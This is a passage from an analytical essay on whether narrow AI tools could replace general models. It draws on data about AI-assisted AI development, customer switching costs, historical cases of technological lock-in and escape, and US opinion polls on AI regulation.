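These habits make it hard to give up AI, but a programmer could keep most of them while moving to a narrow coding tool that takes written requests and edits files in the same way. An office worker who uses one chat window for letters, spreadsheets and translations would have more to relearn. METR has good evidence that programmers depend on AI, but it does not show that they depend on general models.

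### Models that help build their successors

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how AI contributes to its own development. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share was more than 80% in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

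In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure covers more than writing code. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

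IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's estimate of its own product's contribution, based on ratings made by that product.

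Some of the tests in *When AI builds itself* have clearer measures of success. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

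METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR's staff worked at the company over 11 weeks, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers. If the effects of the different causes are additive, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

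The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in its benchmark analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Even so, the evidence of a self-reinforcing gain is stronger here than for user data or habits, because METR measured progress in the models themselves.

### From more code to faster progress

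The amount of code has grown much faster than the models have improved. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. The company acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase in code would more than double a researcher's total output if each line were as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Experiments also need computing power, which faster programming does not increase.

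A simple calculation shows why gains in one part of the work have a limited effect. Suppose half the time it takes to develop a model goes on programming and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes programming c times as fast and the other work r times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5/c + 0.5/r).

| Kind of help | c | r | Overall speedup |
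|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Much faster coding tool | 45 | 1 | 2.0 |
| General model | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |

In this example, a coding tool can at most double the speed of the work, however fast the tool becomes. A general model that also gives modest help with the other half speeds up the work considerably more. This is the main reason to expect general models to benefit most from working on their own successors.

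### Which narrow tools might have this loop

Most narrow tools cannot contribute to their own development. AlphaFold, for example, cannot write the programs or design the experiments and training methods needed to improve it.

Coding tools are the clearest exception, because Cursor's engineers could use one version of their coding model, Composer, to write the software that trains the next. Chip-design tools might benefit less directly. A method like DOSA, which arranges neural network calculations to save time and energy, could lower the cost of training a better version of itself. But it would also lower the cost of training general models, so it wouldn't help narrow tools catch up unless the developers of those tools kept the method to themselves.

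General models can also help people build narrow tools. A weather service could use a coding agent to write and test software for a successor to GraphCast. This spreads some of the benefit of general models, although companies may use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

Even if this help speeds up both kinds of AI equally, it shortens how long a narrow tool stays ahead. A narrow tool with a fourfold advantage keeps its lead for two years if it improves twofold a year and general models improve fourfold. If AI doubles the pace of progress for both, the lead lasts one year. If it doubles the pace only for general models, the lead lasts eight months.

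This loop differs from the one in Arthur's theory because it depends on how developers use their own models, while customers contribute mainly by paying for the models. If a government subsidised hospitals to buy narrow tools, developers of general models would earn less, but they would still use those models to help write the next generation.

### Switching supplier and switching paradigm

Even a company that can easily change suppliers can find it hard to stop using general models. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders in May 2025. Of the 281 who answered a question about foundation models, 80.4% said their organisation used more than one, and 38.4% said it used at least four. The share using more than one ranged from 68.8% in manufacturing to 91.2% in technology.

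The survey probably overstates how common this is. The researchers recruited people through the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital technology, and only 0.5% of those they contacted took part. A company that uses several models may also keep each one for different work rather than switch between them. However, Harvey has shown that at least some companies move work between models.

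Revenue in 2026 follows a similar pattern. A company that grows tenfold a year nearly triples in size relative to one that grows 3.5-fold. Anthropic could gain on OpenAI this quickly because customers were willing to try another supplier. Some of the growth came from new spending, so the figures do not measure how many customers switched. Both companies sell general models.

The two kinds of switch differ most clearly in what a customer would have to change. These are rough judgements for a company that uses one general model for many kinds of work.

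| What the company has | Moving to another general model | Moving to narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Small changes | New settings for each tool |
| Connections to its records | Keeps most of them | Separate connections for each tool |
| Staff skills | Mostly carry over | Training in several tools |
| Test questions | Reuses them all | Divides them among the tools |
| Rare or unexpected tasks | The new model can attempt them | There may be no tool for them |

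Competition between suppliers can even make general models harder to displace by lowering their prices and improving their quality. Similarly, the QWERTY layout became safer to learn once rival typewriter makers offered it, because typists could then switch brands without retraining.

Narrow tools could take over part of a company's work without replacing its general model. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of use on Claude.ai and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. If narrow tools took over all ten, Anthropic would keep about two-thirds of the business traffic, and customers would still need something for their other tasks. These figures combine many customers, so an individual company's work may be concentrated in fewer tasks.

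Neither source measures how much work has already moved to small or specialised models. The survey by Asoni and colleagues covered only generative AI, so a hospital that used a separate system to read scans every day could still count as a user of general models alone. A better study would track the same companies over time and record their spending on each kind of system, including systems that run on their own computers.

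### How deeply businesses use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, 87% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI, which shows how unusual that sample was.

Many companies that use AI have gained little from it financially. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The rest might lose little by switching to a different kind of system, although some may depend on AI in ways that don't appear in profits.

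Three in four US businesses don't yet use AI, so most potential customers are still fairly free to choose. They have no instructions to rewrite or staff to retrain. A company that wanted to establish narrow tools could sell to them instead of persuading existing users to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about owners who sell below cost works best in a market like this, where most customers have yet to buy.

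Narrow tools might also suit some companies that are holding back. When Asoni and colleagues asked about obstacles to using generative AI, 44% of those who answered mentioned unclear uses and 60% mentioned limited expertise. A tool that only checks invoices has an obvious use and needs less explanation. But a seller can meet the same need with a specialised product that runs on a general model, as Harvey does in law.

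Developers are much more committed to general models than their customers are, and their contracts for chips and data centres remain in force even if adoption is slow. If sales disappointed investors, developers might have to cut back on general models, but customers would not necessarily put the money they saved into narrow tools. A business buying its first AI system can therefore choose narrow tools more easily than leading developers can switch to building them.

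### AI agents make conversion cheaper

Coding agents have also reduced the cost of rewriting code, one of the traditional costs of leaving a technology. In 2000 the software writer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and other companies, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting.

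The fastest was at Bun, which makes tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a version of Claude that was not yet public, so other companies could not have done the same at the time.

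GitHub's conversion was more cautious. Its engineers converted the software that runs its Copilot agent into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. They kept releasing new versions throughout and checked 128 separate sets of changes with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

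The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. Thompson and Spanuth had estimated that adapting software to a specialised chip cost $11 a line, which would come to $8.8 million for a program of this size. The two jobs are different, and the AI bill leaves out salaries. If salaries cost four times as much as the AI, the total would still be only 75 cents a line.

Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages used to lock companies in but increasingly do not. Hashimoto thought that Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two, and that even Rust was therefore now "expendable".

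Moving from a general model to narrow tools is harder than moving between programming languages. Bun's engineers had a working program to copy and a finished language to move it to. Suppose an insurer uses a general model to read claims and wants to switch to a narrow claims reader. Somebody would first have to train the claims reader, which requires data and computing power as well as code. An agent could then rewrite the insurer's software to use it, run both systems on last year's claims, and compare the results. Agents therefore help more with connecting to a narrow tool than with creating one.

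Cheaper conversion also makes it easier to move from narrow tools to general models. A bank could use the same kind of agent to replace an old fraud detector with a general model. Lower switching costs weaken lock-in by making smaller differences in price and quality worth acting on, but they favour narrow tools only where those tools are better or cheaper. Where general models are improving faster, lower switching costs could help them replace the remaining specialised systems sooner.

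The agents may become the new source of dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over the production of software, control over the means of producing it becomes more important. A company whose engineers barely know their newly converted code could still move it to another system, but would probably need an agent to do it. That agent could be a narrow coding tool if one were good enough, though Sumner used a general model for Bun.

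## Historical cases of displaced and persistent technologies

An AI agent can move a large program to a new language in 11 days, but industries have usually taken decades to leave an established technology, and some never have. The history of AI includes two fast changes, and in both, each user could benefit from switching even if no one else did. Railways, carmakers, farmers and chemical companies found it harder to switch because much of the benefit depended on what other people did or went to people who were not paying for the change.

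### Britain's small coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried Britain's coal. Coal mines and other private firms owned many of these wagons, and the railways pulled them. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, blames the small wagons' survival on this scattered ownership and on tracks, sidings and loading equipment that suited them. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that modern, larger wagons under railway control would have saved about 56% of operating costs and earned a social return of about 24% on the investment.

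The railways would have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. They also had to compensate the owners of any wagons they removed. Suppose a new wagon costs £100 and saves £24 a year, a return of 24%. If the railway must also pay £100 to the owner of the old wagon, its return falls to 12%. Society loses nothing from this transfer, but the railway may no longer find the investment worthwhile.

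A Royal Commission favoured 20-ton wagons in its report of March 1926. According to Hansard (1927), the record of British parliamentary proceedings, private owners registered 6,043 new 12-ton coal wagons in 1926 and only 215 of the 20-ton type. These figures are a poor test of the commission's influence, because some orders came before its report and a long mining dispute disrupted the trade. Still, owners were buying new wagons that would keep the old system going for decades.

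Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that the small wagons were not a mistake, because they let customers take small deliveries and avoid expensive road transport. Scott replied that few customers had benefited from this. Van Vleck's lower estimate of the possible savings also assumed that the ownership and regulation of wagons would stay the same, although these were much of the problem.

The government nationalised the coal mines in 1947 and the railways in 1948. British Railways started with about half a million wagons that the state had bought from private owners, according to *Post Nationalisation Wagon Development*, a page on a railway enthusiasts' site. One owner now bore the costs and received the savings, and Puffert says a remedy followed quickly. He considers this a plausible example of Liebowitz and Margolis's third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind that they expect to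 be very rare. Confirming this would require showing that changing the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the political difficulties, which Scott did not examine.

### The southern railroads' two-day conversion

Railroads in the American South had a similar problem with track width, or gauge, and solved it in 36 hours. The first American lines served local needs, so their engineers had little reason to match the gauge of distant railroads. By the 1880s most of the country used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but around 70% of southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, workers used steam hoists to move each car onto a different set of wheels. The mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

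No southern railroad could gain much by converting alone. A line at the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, coordinated the conversion. The association had fixed freight prices since 1875. In July 1885 its members decided to convert, and they settled the plan the following February. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. The compatible share of southern track rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

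The work was also cheap. Gross estimates that it cost at least $1.2 million in total, or about $92 a mile. One railroad spent roughly 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had been costing it each year, so it could have recovered the money in about 19 months.

The cartel already had ways to enforce agreements among its members. It placed agents in stations, audited accounts, collected 20% of revenue as a deposit, and cut off railroads that refused to join from through traffic. It also kept prices from falling, so the railroads kept the savings and customers gained only better service. On the shorter routes that Gross studied, the share of freight travelling entirely by rail rose from 40% to 56% at the expense of steamships, but total shipments did not measurably increase.

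Gross suggests that the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without a cartel or mergers. Other regions had already converted more gradually, so a cartel was probably needed only to convert quickly. Congress outlawed such cartels in 1890. AI developers who agreed among themselves to stop making general models could face the same law unless a government authorised the agreement.

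Railway gauges have also persisted. Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each. Spain kept a different gauge from France, and Puffert cites an estimate that converting it would cost $5 billion. Many engineers would choose a gauge wider than the standard if they could start again, but every region that has resolved its differences has settled on one of the earliest gauges. A developer that moved to narrow tools today would be leaving the majority, whereas the southern railroads were joining a standard that nearly everyone else already used.

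### Electric cars and the choice of a battery

Cowan and Hulten were pessimistic in 1996 about a rapid move to electric cars, and no such move happened in the next decade. Carmakers did not know whether to build cars that store electricity in a battery or cars that carry hydrogen and turn it into electricity in a fuel cell. Battery cars need charging stations, fuel-cell cars need hydrogen production and filling stations, and each needs different suppliers.

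*Global Coordination Challenges in the Transition to Clean Technology* (Dugoua and Dumas, 2023) uses patents to track carmakers' choice between fuel cells and batteries. Carmakers favoured fuel cells from the late 1990s, and around 2005 the prevailing view was that fuel cells would dominate long-range cars. By 2007 fuel-cell patenting had stalled, and it then fell sharply while battery patenting soared. Nearly all the large carmakers switched to batteries within five years of the first. They were closely connected, with half of all pairs of carmakers sharing a supplier.

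No international body arranged carmakers' shift from hydrogen fuel cells to batteries. National plans differed until about 2010, and public funding for fuel cells tended to follow the companies' patents. Dugoua and Dumas credit the electronics industry, where demand for laptops and smartphones had funded better lithium-ion batteries and the factories to make them. Carmakers could use both. Nothing comparable happened for hydrogen. Government support then helped settle expectations in favor of batteries, and large investments followed.

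Patents record what companies researched, so they are better evidence of when companies changed direction than of why drivers bought the cars. Kovacs, Horváth and Sebrek give more weight to governments and the public in *Innovation based on the co-evolution of institutions and firms*, where they describe the transition as the joint result of regulation, changing social expectations and company strategy.

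A quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were electric, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The shift to electric cars is real but slow and unfinished. Twenty-nine years after Cowan and Hulten's assessment, they still made up only about 5% of all cars on the road. The IEA expects their share of sales to reach 29% in 2026, with more than 60% in China, according to *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, as Digital Today notes. Without any new policies, the IEA projects a share of around 50% in 2035.

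Narrow AI tools would avoid part of the carmakers' problem. A weather model and a tool for reading mammograms don't need to share a fuel or a supplier, so their developers don't have to agree on a design. In Dugoua and Dumas's framework, companies can explore different options when the technologies don't depend on one another. This independence makes it easier for narrow tools to coexist with general models, but it doesn't give developers of general models a reason to stop building them.

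### Pest control, from broad sprays to targeted methods

Integrated pest management is one of the closest precedents for moving from a broad technology to narrow ones. It is the main targeted alternative to spraying a chemical that kills most insects, and it combines natural predators, crop rotation, careful monitoring and limited spraying to control particular pests. Farmers who use it accept some damage when prevention would cost more than the lost crop.

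Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, set out to explain why chemical control had remained dominant. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, summarise some of their reasons and add to them:

- Chemicals that a neighbour sprays also kill the predators on which a targeted method relies, so a farmer may be unable to switch alone.
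- Research spending on chemical control had been about five times that on biological control.
- A targeted programme has to suit a particular crop, region and season, so much of the research must be done again for each one.
Narrow AI tools share the drawback of targeted programmes, because their developers have to repeat some of the work in every field.

Farmers in some places have escaped their reliance on heavy insecticide use. Cotton growers in southern Texas sprayed so much that major pests became resistant, and by the early 1970s the industry there was close to collapse. Growers then adopted cotton varieties with a shorter season, along with older practices that kept insect numbers down. The new system spread widely because spraying had stopped working and each grower who switched spent less on insecticide, fertiliser and irrigation and earned more.

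The boll weevil, another cotton pest, took much more organisation to eliminate. Growers, state governments and the federal government cooperated to clear it from 98% of the area it had invaded in the United States. Joint action was essential because weevils from one untreated farm could reinfest the others. The programme relied on heavy spraying but eventually reduced insecticide use greatly.

Worldwide, however, farmers used 3.73 million tonnes of pesticide ingredients in 2023, twice as much as in 1990, according to FAO's *Pesticides use and trade. 1990–2023* (2025). Tonnage can mislead because newer chemicals may be stronger or weaker per kilogram, but Science Media Centre Spain's *The use, toxicity and ecological harm of pesticides are increasing* (2026) describes a study that accounted for toxicity. It found that the total toxicity of the pesticides applied increased for six of eight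 groups of species between 2013 and 2019. Targeted methods have therefore prevailed in particular crops and regions while use of the broad technology has kept growing, much as narrow AI tools now coexist with general models.

### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a broad technology too. They were stable, nonflammable and barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

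Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries stopped almost all production by the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. World CFC consumption fell by more than 90% between 1986 and 2004.

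When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, companies did not have substitutes for every use of CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The treaty gave chemical companies a guaranteed market for substitutes that cost more than CFCs, so CFC makers could profit from the switch. In 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

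Most of the substitutes for CFCs had narrower uses. Spray can manufacturers switched to gases such as butane, which would be dangerous in many other uses. Refrigerators and car air conditioners got new coolants, and electronics factories switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that parts needed no cleaning. Some of the new coolants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

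The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. Scientists could check overall emissions by sampling the air, without relying on factory records. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The cheating had lasted for years, but emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action.

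### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the late 1980s, AI companies abandoned expert systems, a family of narrow programs that applied rules engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. The best-known commercial example, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and was developing hundreds more.

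The rules in expert systems were expensive to maintain. XCON had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and engineers revised roughly half of them every year as products changed. Expert systems also failed on cases their rules did not cover, and most could not learn from their mistakes. Many projects never recovered their costs, and customers and government funders lost interest.

Many developers wrote these systems in the programming language Lisp and ran them on special computers called Lisp machines, which often cost more than $50,000. By 1987, ordinary workstations from Sun and other makers could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Programmers could move much of their work to these workstations, helped by Common Lisp, a shared version of the language published in 1984. Lisp Machines Inc., which made the special computers, went bankrupt in 1987. Its rival Symbolics was still selling new models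 in the early 1990s, although popular histories often say that the market disappeared in a single year.

Customers discarded the machines, many of the rule collections, and much of the work of the engineers who maintained them. They kept ordinary computers, and some kept the rules too. Banks and insurers, for example, still use software that applies explicit rules. A Sun workstation saved its buyer money whether or not anyone else bought one, so the hardware changed quickly without any agreement among buyers.

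When expert systems declined, no replacement was ready. Much of the funding left AI, and the statistical methods that later replaced expert systems were mostly narrow as well. Similarly, if confidence in general models collapsed, investors who had lost money on chatbots might fund narrow AI tools, but they might also invest outside AI.

### From task-specific models to general ones

The most recent case is the displacement of narrow models by general ones, which a shift to narrow tools would have to reverse. In early 2018, a company that wanted to translate text, detect angry reviews and pick out names in documents would usually have trained a separate model for each job. Researchers often designed a different kind of network for each task too.

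In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a model trained on a large collection of general text. A developer could download it and fine-tune a copy for one task in about an hour on a single Google AI chip, or in a few hours on a graphics processor. BERT set records on 11 language tasks. A year later Google was using it to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In 2021 the Stanford paper "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", which introduced the term "foundation model", reported that almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few such models.

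At this stage developers still made a specialised copy for every task. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, needed only written instructions and perhaps a few examples. It scored 71.8 on a collection of difficult language tests, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but well below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. So a general model was useful before it was the most accurate choice, because users did not have to collect thousands of labelled examples to retrain it. ChatGPT brought this way of working to the public in November 2022.

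Language processing moved from task-specific systems to general models in about four years. Developers discarded many task-specific designs and much of the software that had passed text from one specialised stage to the next. They kept their chips, programming libraries and general engineering skills, and turned many of the old labelled datasets into tests for the new models. Weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and autonomous driving continued to rely largely on separate systems.

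The shift from task-specific to general models shows that AI developers can drop an approach quickly, but the conditions favoured speed. Each team got better results or did less work as soon as it switched, and a typical task-specific model had cost little to build. Neither condition holds for a leading developer switching from general models to narrow tools now. It would give up customers, and it has data-centre contracts that run into the 2030s and beyond.

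### The trouble with studying only escapes

Cowan and Hulten's routes out of lock-in came from thinking about how an established technology might lose its place. A reader who looks only at technologies that did lose it can easily overrate whatever was present at the time. An invented set of 100 locked-in technologies shows how:

| | Government had regulated | Government had not regulated |
|---|---|---|
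| Technology lost its position | 8 | 2 |
| Technology kept its position | 60 | 30 |
| Share that lost its position | 12% | 6% |

Regulation fails 88% of the time in the full set of cases. Someone who studied only the ten escapes might conclude that it usually works, because eight of them involved regulation. If cases with and without regulation are otherwise alike, regulation doubles the chance of an escape, but only to 12%.

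Researchers cannot confidently fill in the bottom half of such a table, because a technology that stays in use produces few events to write about, while a phase-out produces treaties, dates and histories. Alternatives that never reached the market may leave almost no record. By contrast, economists who study path dependence look for striking cases of persistence, such as the QWERTY keyboard, and this focus can make lock-in seem more common than it is.

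Whether a technology counts as displaced or persistent also depends on the date and the area considered. An observer in 1938 would have called the coal wagons permanent, and one in 1996 could have said the same about petrol cars. Pest control counts as an escape in Texas cotton fields but as persistence in the world totals. These seven cases are therefore useful for seeing what helped or blocked a change, but a count of three or four successes out of seven is no basis for estimating the odds for AI.

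### The seven cases compared

The last row covers a full replacement of general models by narrow tools, for comparison with the historical cases. The entries are rough judgements, and "alone" means without waiting for others to switch.

| Case | Was a substitute ready? | Did adopters gain alone? | Who had to agree? | Could others check? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal wagons | Yes | Rarely | Railways and many wagon owners | Easily | Over 30 years after Veblen's complaint |
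| Southern railway gauge | Yes | Rarely | Members of one cartel | Easily | Under a year from decision to conversion |
| Electric cars | Not until better batteries arrived | Rarely at first | Carmakers, suppliers, energy companies and governments | Easily | 29 years from the 1996 assessment to a quarter of sales |
| Pest control | For some crops | Sometimes | Often neighbouring farmers | With field inspections | About a decade in southern Texas; unfinished worldwide |
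| CFCs | For some uses | Rarely before the treaty | Governments and a few large producers | Yes, partly by sampling the air | About 8 years from treaty to near-total phase-out in industrial countries |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | For the machines | Yes, for the machines | Nobody | No need | About 6 years |
| Task-specific language models | Yes, from 2018 | Yes | Nobody | No need | About 4 years |
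| General models to narrow tools | In some fields | Some customers; few leading developers | Leading developers and probably several governments | Partly | Unknown |

A ready substitute was not enough to displace an older technology, since Britain had good large wagons for decades but used few of them. Nor did a substitute always have to exist at the start, because the Montreal Protocol helped create some of the substitutes it relied on. Private gain distinguished the fast cases from the slow ones better than a ready substitute did. Where adopters could not gain by switching alone, they needed an organisation with some power over them, such as the southern cartel or the governments behind the Montreal Protocol.

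Because there are only a few leading AI developers, their position looks more like that of the southern railroads than that of the wagon owners. But the railroads all expected to profit after converting. If AI developers expected to lose money even if they all switched to narrow tools together, they would be more like the makers of CFCs before the treaty, and would need a law or a profitable substitute.

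### Where the analogies fail

Nobody has a test for whether an AI system is narrow that is as simple as measuring the distance between two rails or identifying a molecule. A coding tool may also be able to answer legal and medical questions, and a developer can hide an ability without removing it. An inspector might detect a very large training run from its chips and electricity use, but these would not show whether the run produced a general model or an unusually large protein model. Outsiders also have no equivalent of air sampling that would let them detect a secret general model without access to the developer's computers.

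The substitutes also differ in how much users lose. A train on narrower track still reaches the same city. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and most owners never knew that anything had changed. A set of narrow tools could handle a company's most common tasks but not a request that nobody had planned for, and users would notice the loss.

Cheating would probably bring a larger advantage in AI than it did with CFC-11. A factory that secretly made CFC-11 could undercut its competitors, but making the chemical did not help it invent a better one. A developer that secretly kept improving general models could use each model to help build the next, so its lead might grow for as long as the secret lasted. Six years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the report that revealed it, which would be a very long time in AI.

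Heavy spraying bred resistant insects, so this broad method of pest control became worse for its own users. General models may not be displaced in this way, since wider use has so far coincided with better models and lower prices. A serious accident could change opinion, but it would not necessarily make the models less useful to the companies that sell them.

A sudden loss of old assets can also free people to switch to something else. Wolff and Recke mention that bush fires destroyed cocoa plantations in Ghana in 1983. Replanting would have been expensive, and farmers turned to vegetables, which brought in money sooner. AI chips wear out within several years, but companies replace them a few at a time, as railways replace track. Each new purchase has to work with everything they already own, so they may never get the same chance to switch.

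Finally, a general model is harder to eliminate than railroad track or a factory because it is information. The southern railroads had no wide track left after they moved the rails, and CFC producers could close or convert their factories. But developers have already published the weights of capable general models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep and copy them. A shift to narrow tools could end the leading companies' expensive work on improving those models, but it could not take them out of use.

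## Surveys, forecasts and stated intentions

Leading developers and probably several governments would have to agree before narrow tools could replace general models, and the governments would need voters to at least tolerate the change. Americans tell pollsters that they want much tighter control of advanced AI. It is less clear whether they would give up general models for narrow tools, because the main polls on advanced AI did not offer that choice.

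### What people objected to

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is based on the firm's interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

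*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, found that 64% of respondents thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. 57% thought the same about expert-level AI, and only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible. The institute, which Anthony Aguirre runs, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

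The descriptions combined autonomy, generality and capability, which are separate in Aguirre's own diagram. Someone who disliked only AI acting on its own would therefore have given the same answer as someone who disliked its generality. Only the person who disliked generality has a reason to prefer narrow tools, because a narrow tool can also act on its own.

Of the same people, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, a larger share than for any other benefit on the list. Some might be just as happy with a narrow tool that helped find the cures, but the interviewers did not ask. A better question would give people a choice between continuing work on general models under strict rules and ending that work while spending more on separate medical and scientific tools. It would also mention what people might lose with each option.

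### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on which alternatives respondents are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The proposed ban would last until research proved more powerful AI safe.

| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
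|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This is literally also a temporary ban, yet it got about four times as much support as the ban offered as an alternative to safety standards. "Smarter than humans" may sound more alarming than "more powerful than today's", but people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they see no alternative. A proposal to allow only narrow tools would probably get strong support if the alternative were an unregulated race, and much less if it were strict standards for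 general models.

Poll questions that bundle several policies together also make it hard to tell which ones respondents support. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between two visions of AI in February 2026. Eighty percent preferred the one that kept humans in charge, and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. The more popular vision also included protection for children, privacy rights and legal responsibility for companies, so respondents who cared only about protecting children could not choose that alone.

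People also support several policies at once when they consider each one separately. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, so at least 37% backed both. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

### What people do and how they vote

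Distrust has not kept people away from general models. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily, yet more respondents expected AI to affect them badly than well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans had tried one or more of the major AI tools by November 2024, and that the share has since risen to 72%. Many people seem to want limits on a product they intend to keep using, which favours setting rules for general models over removing them.

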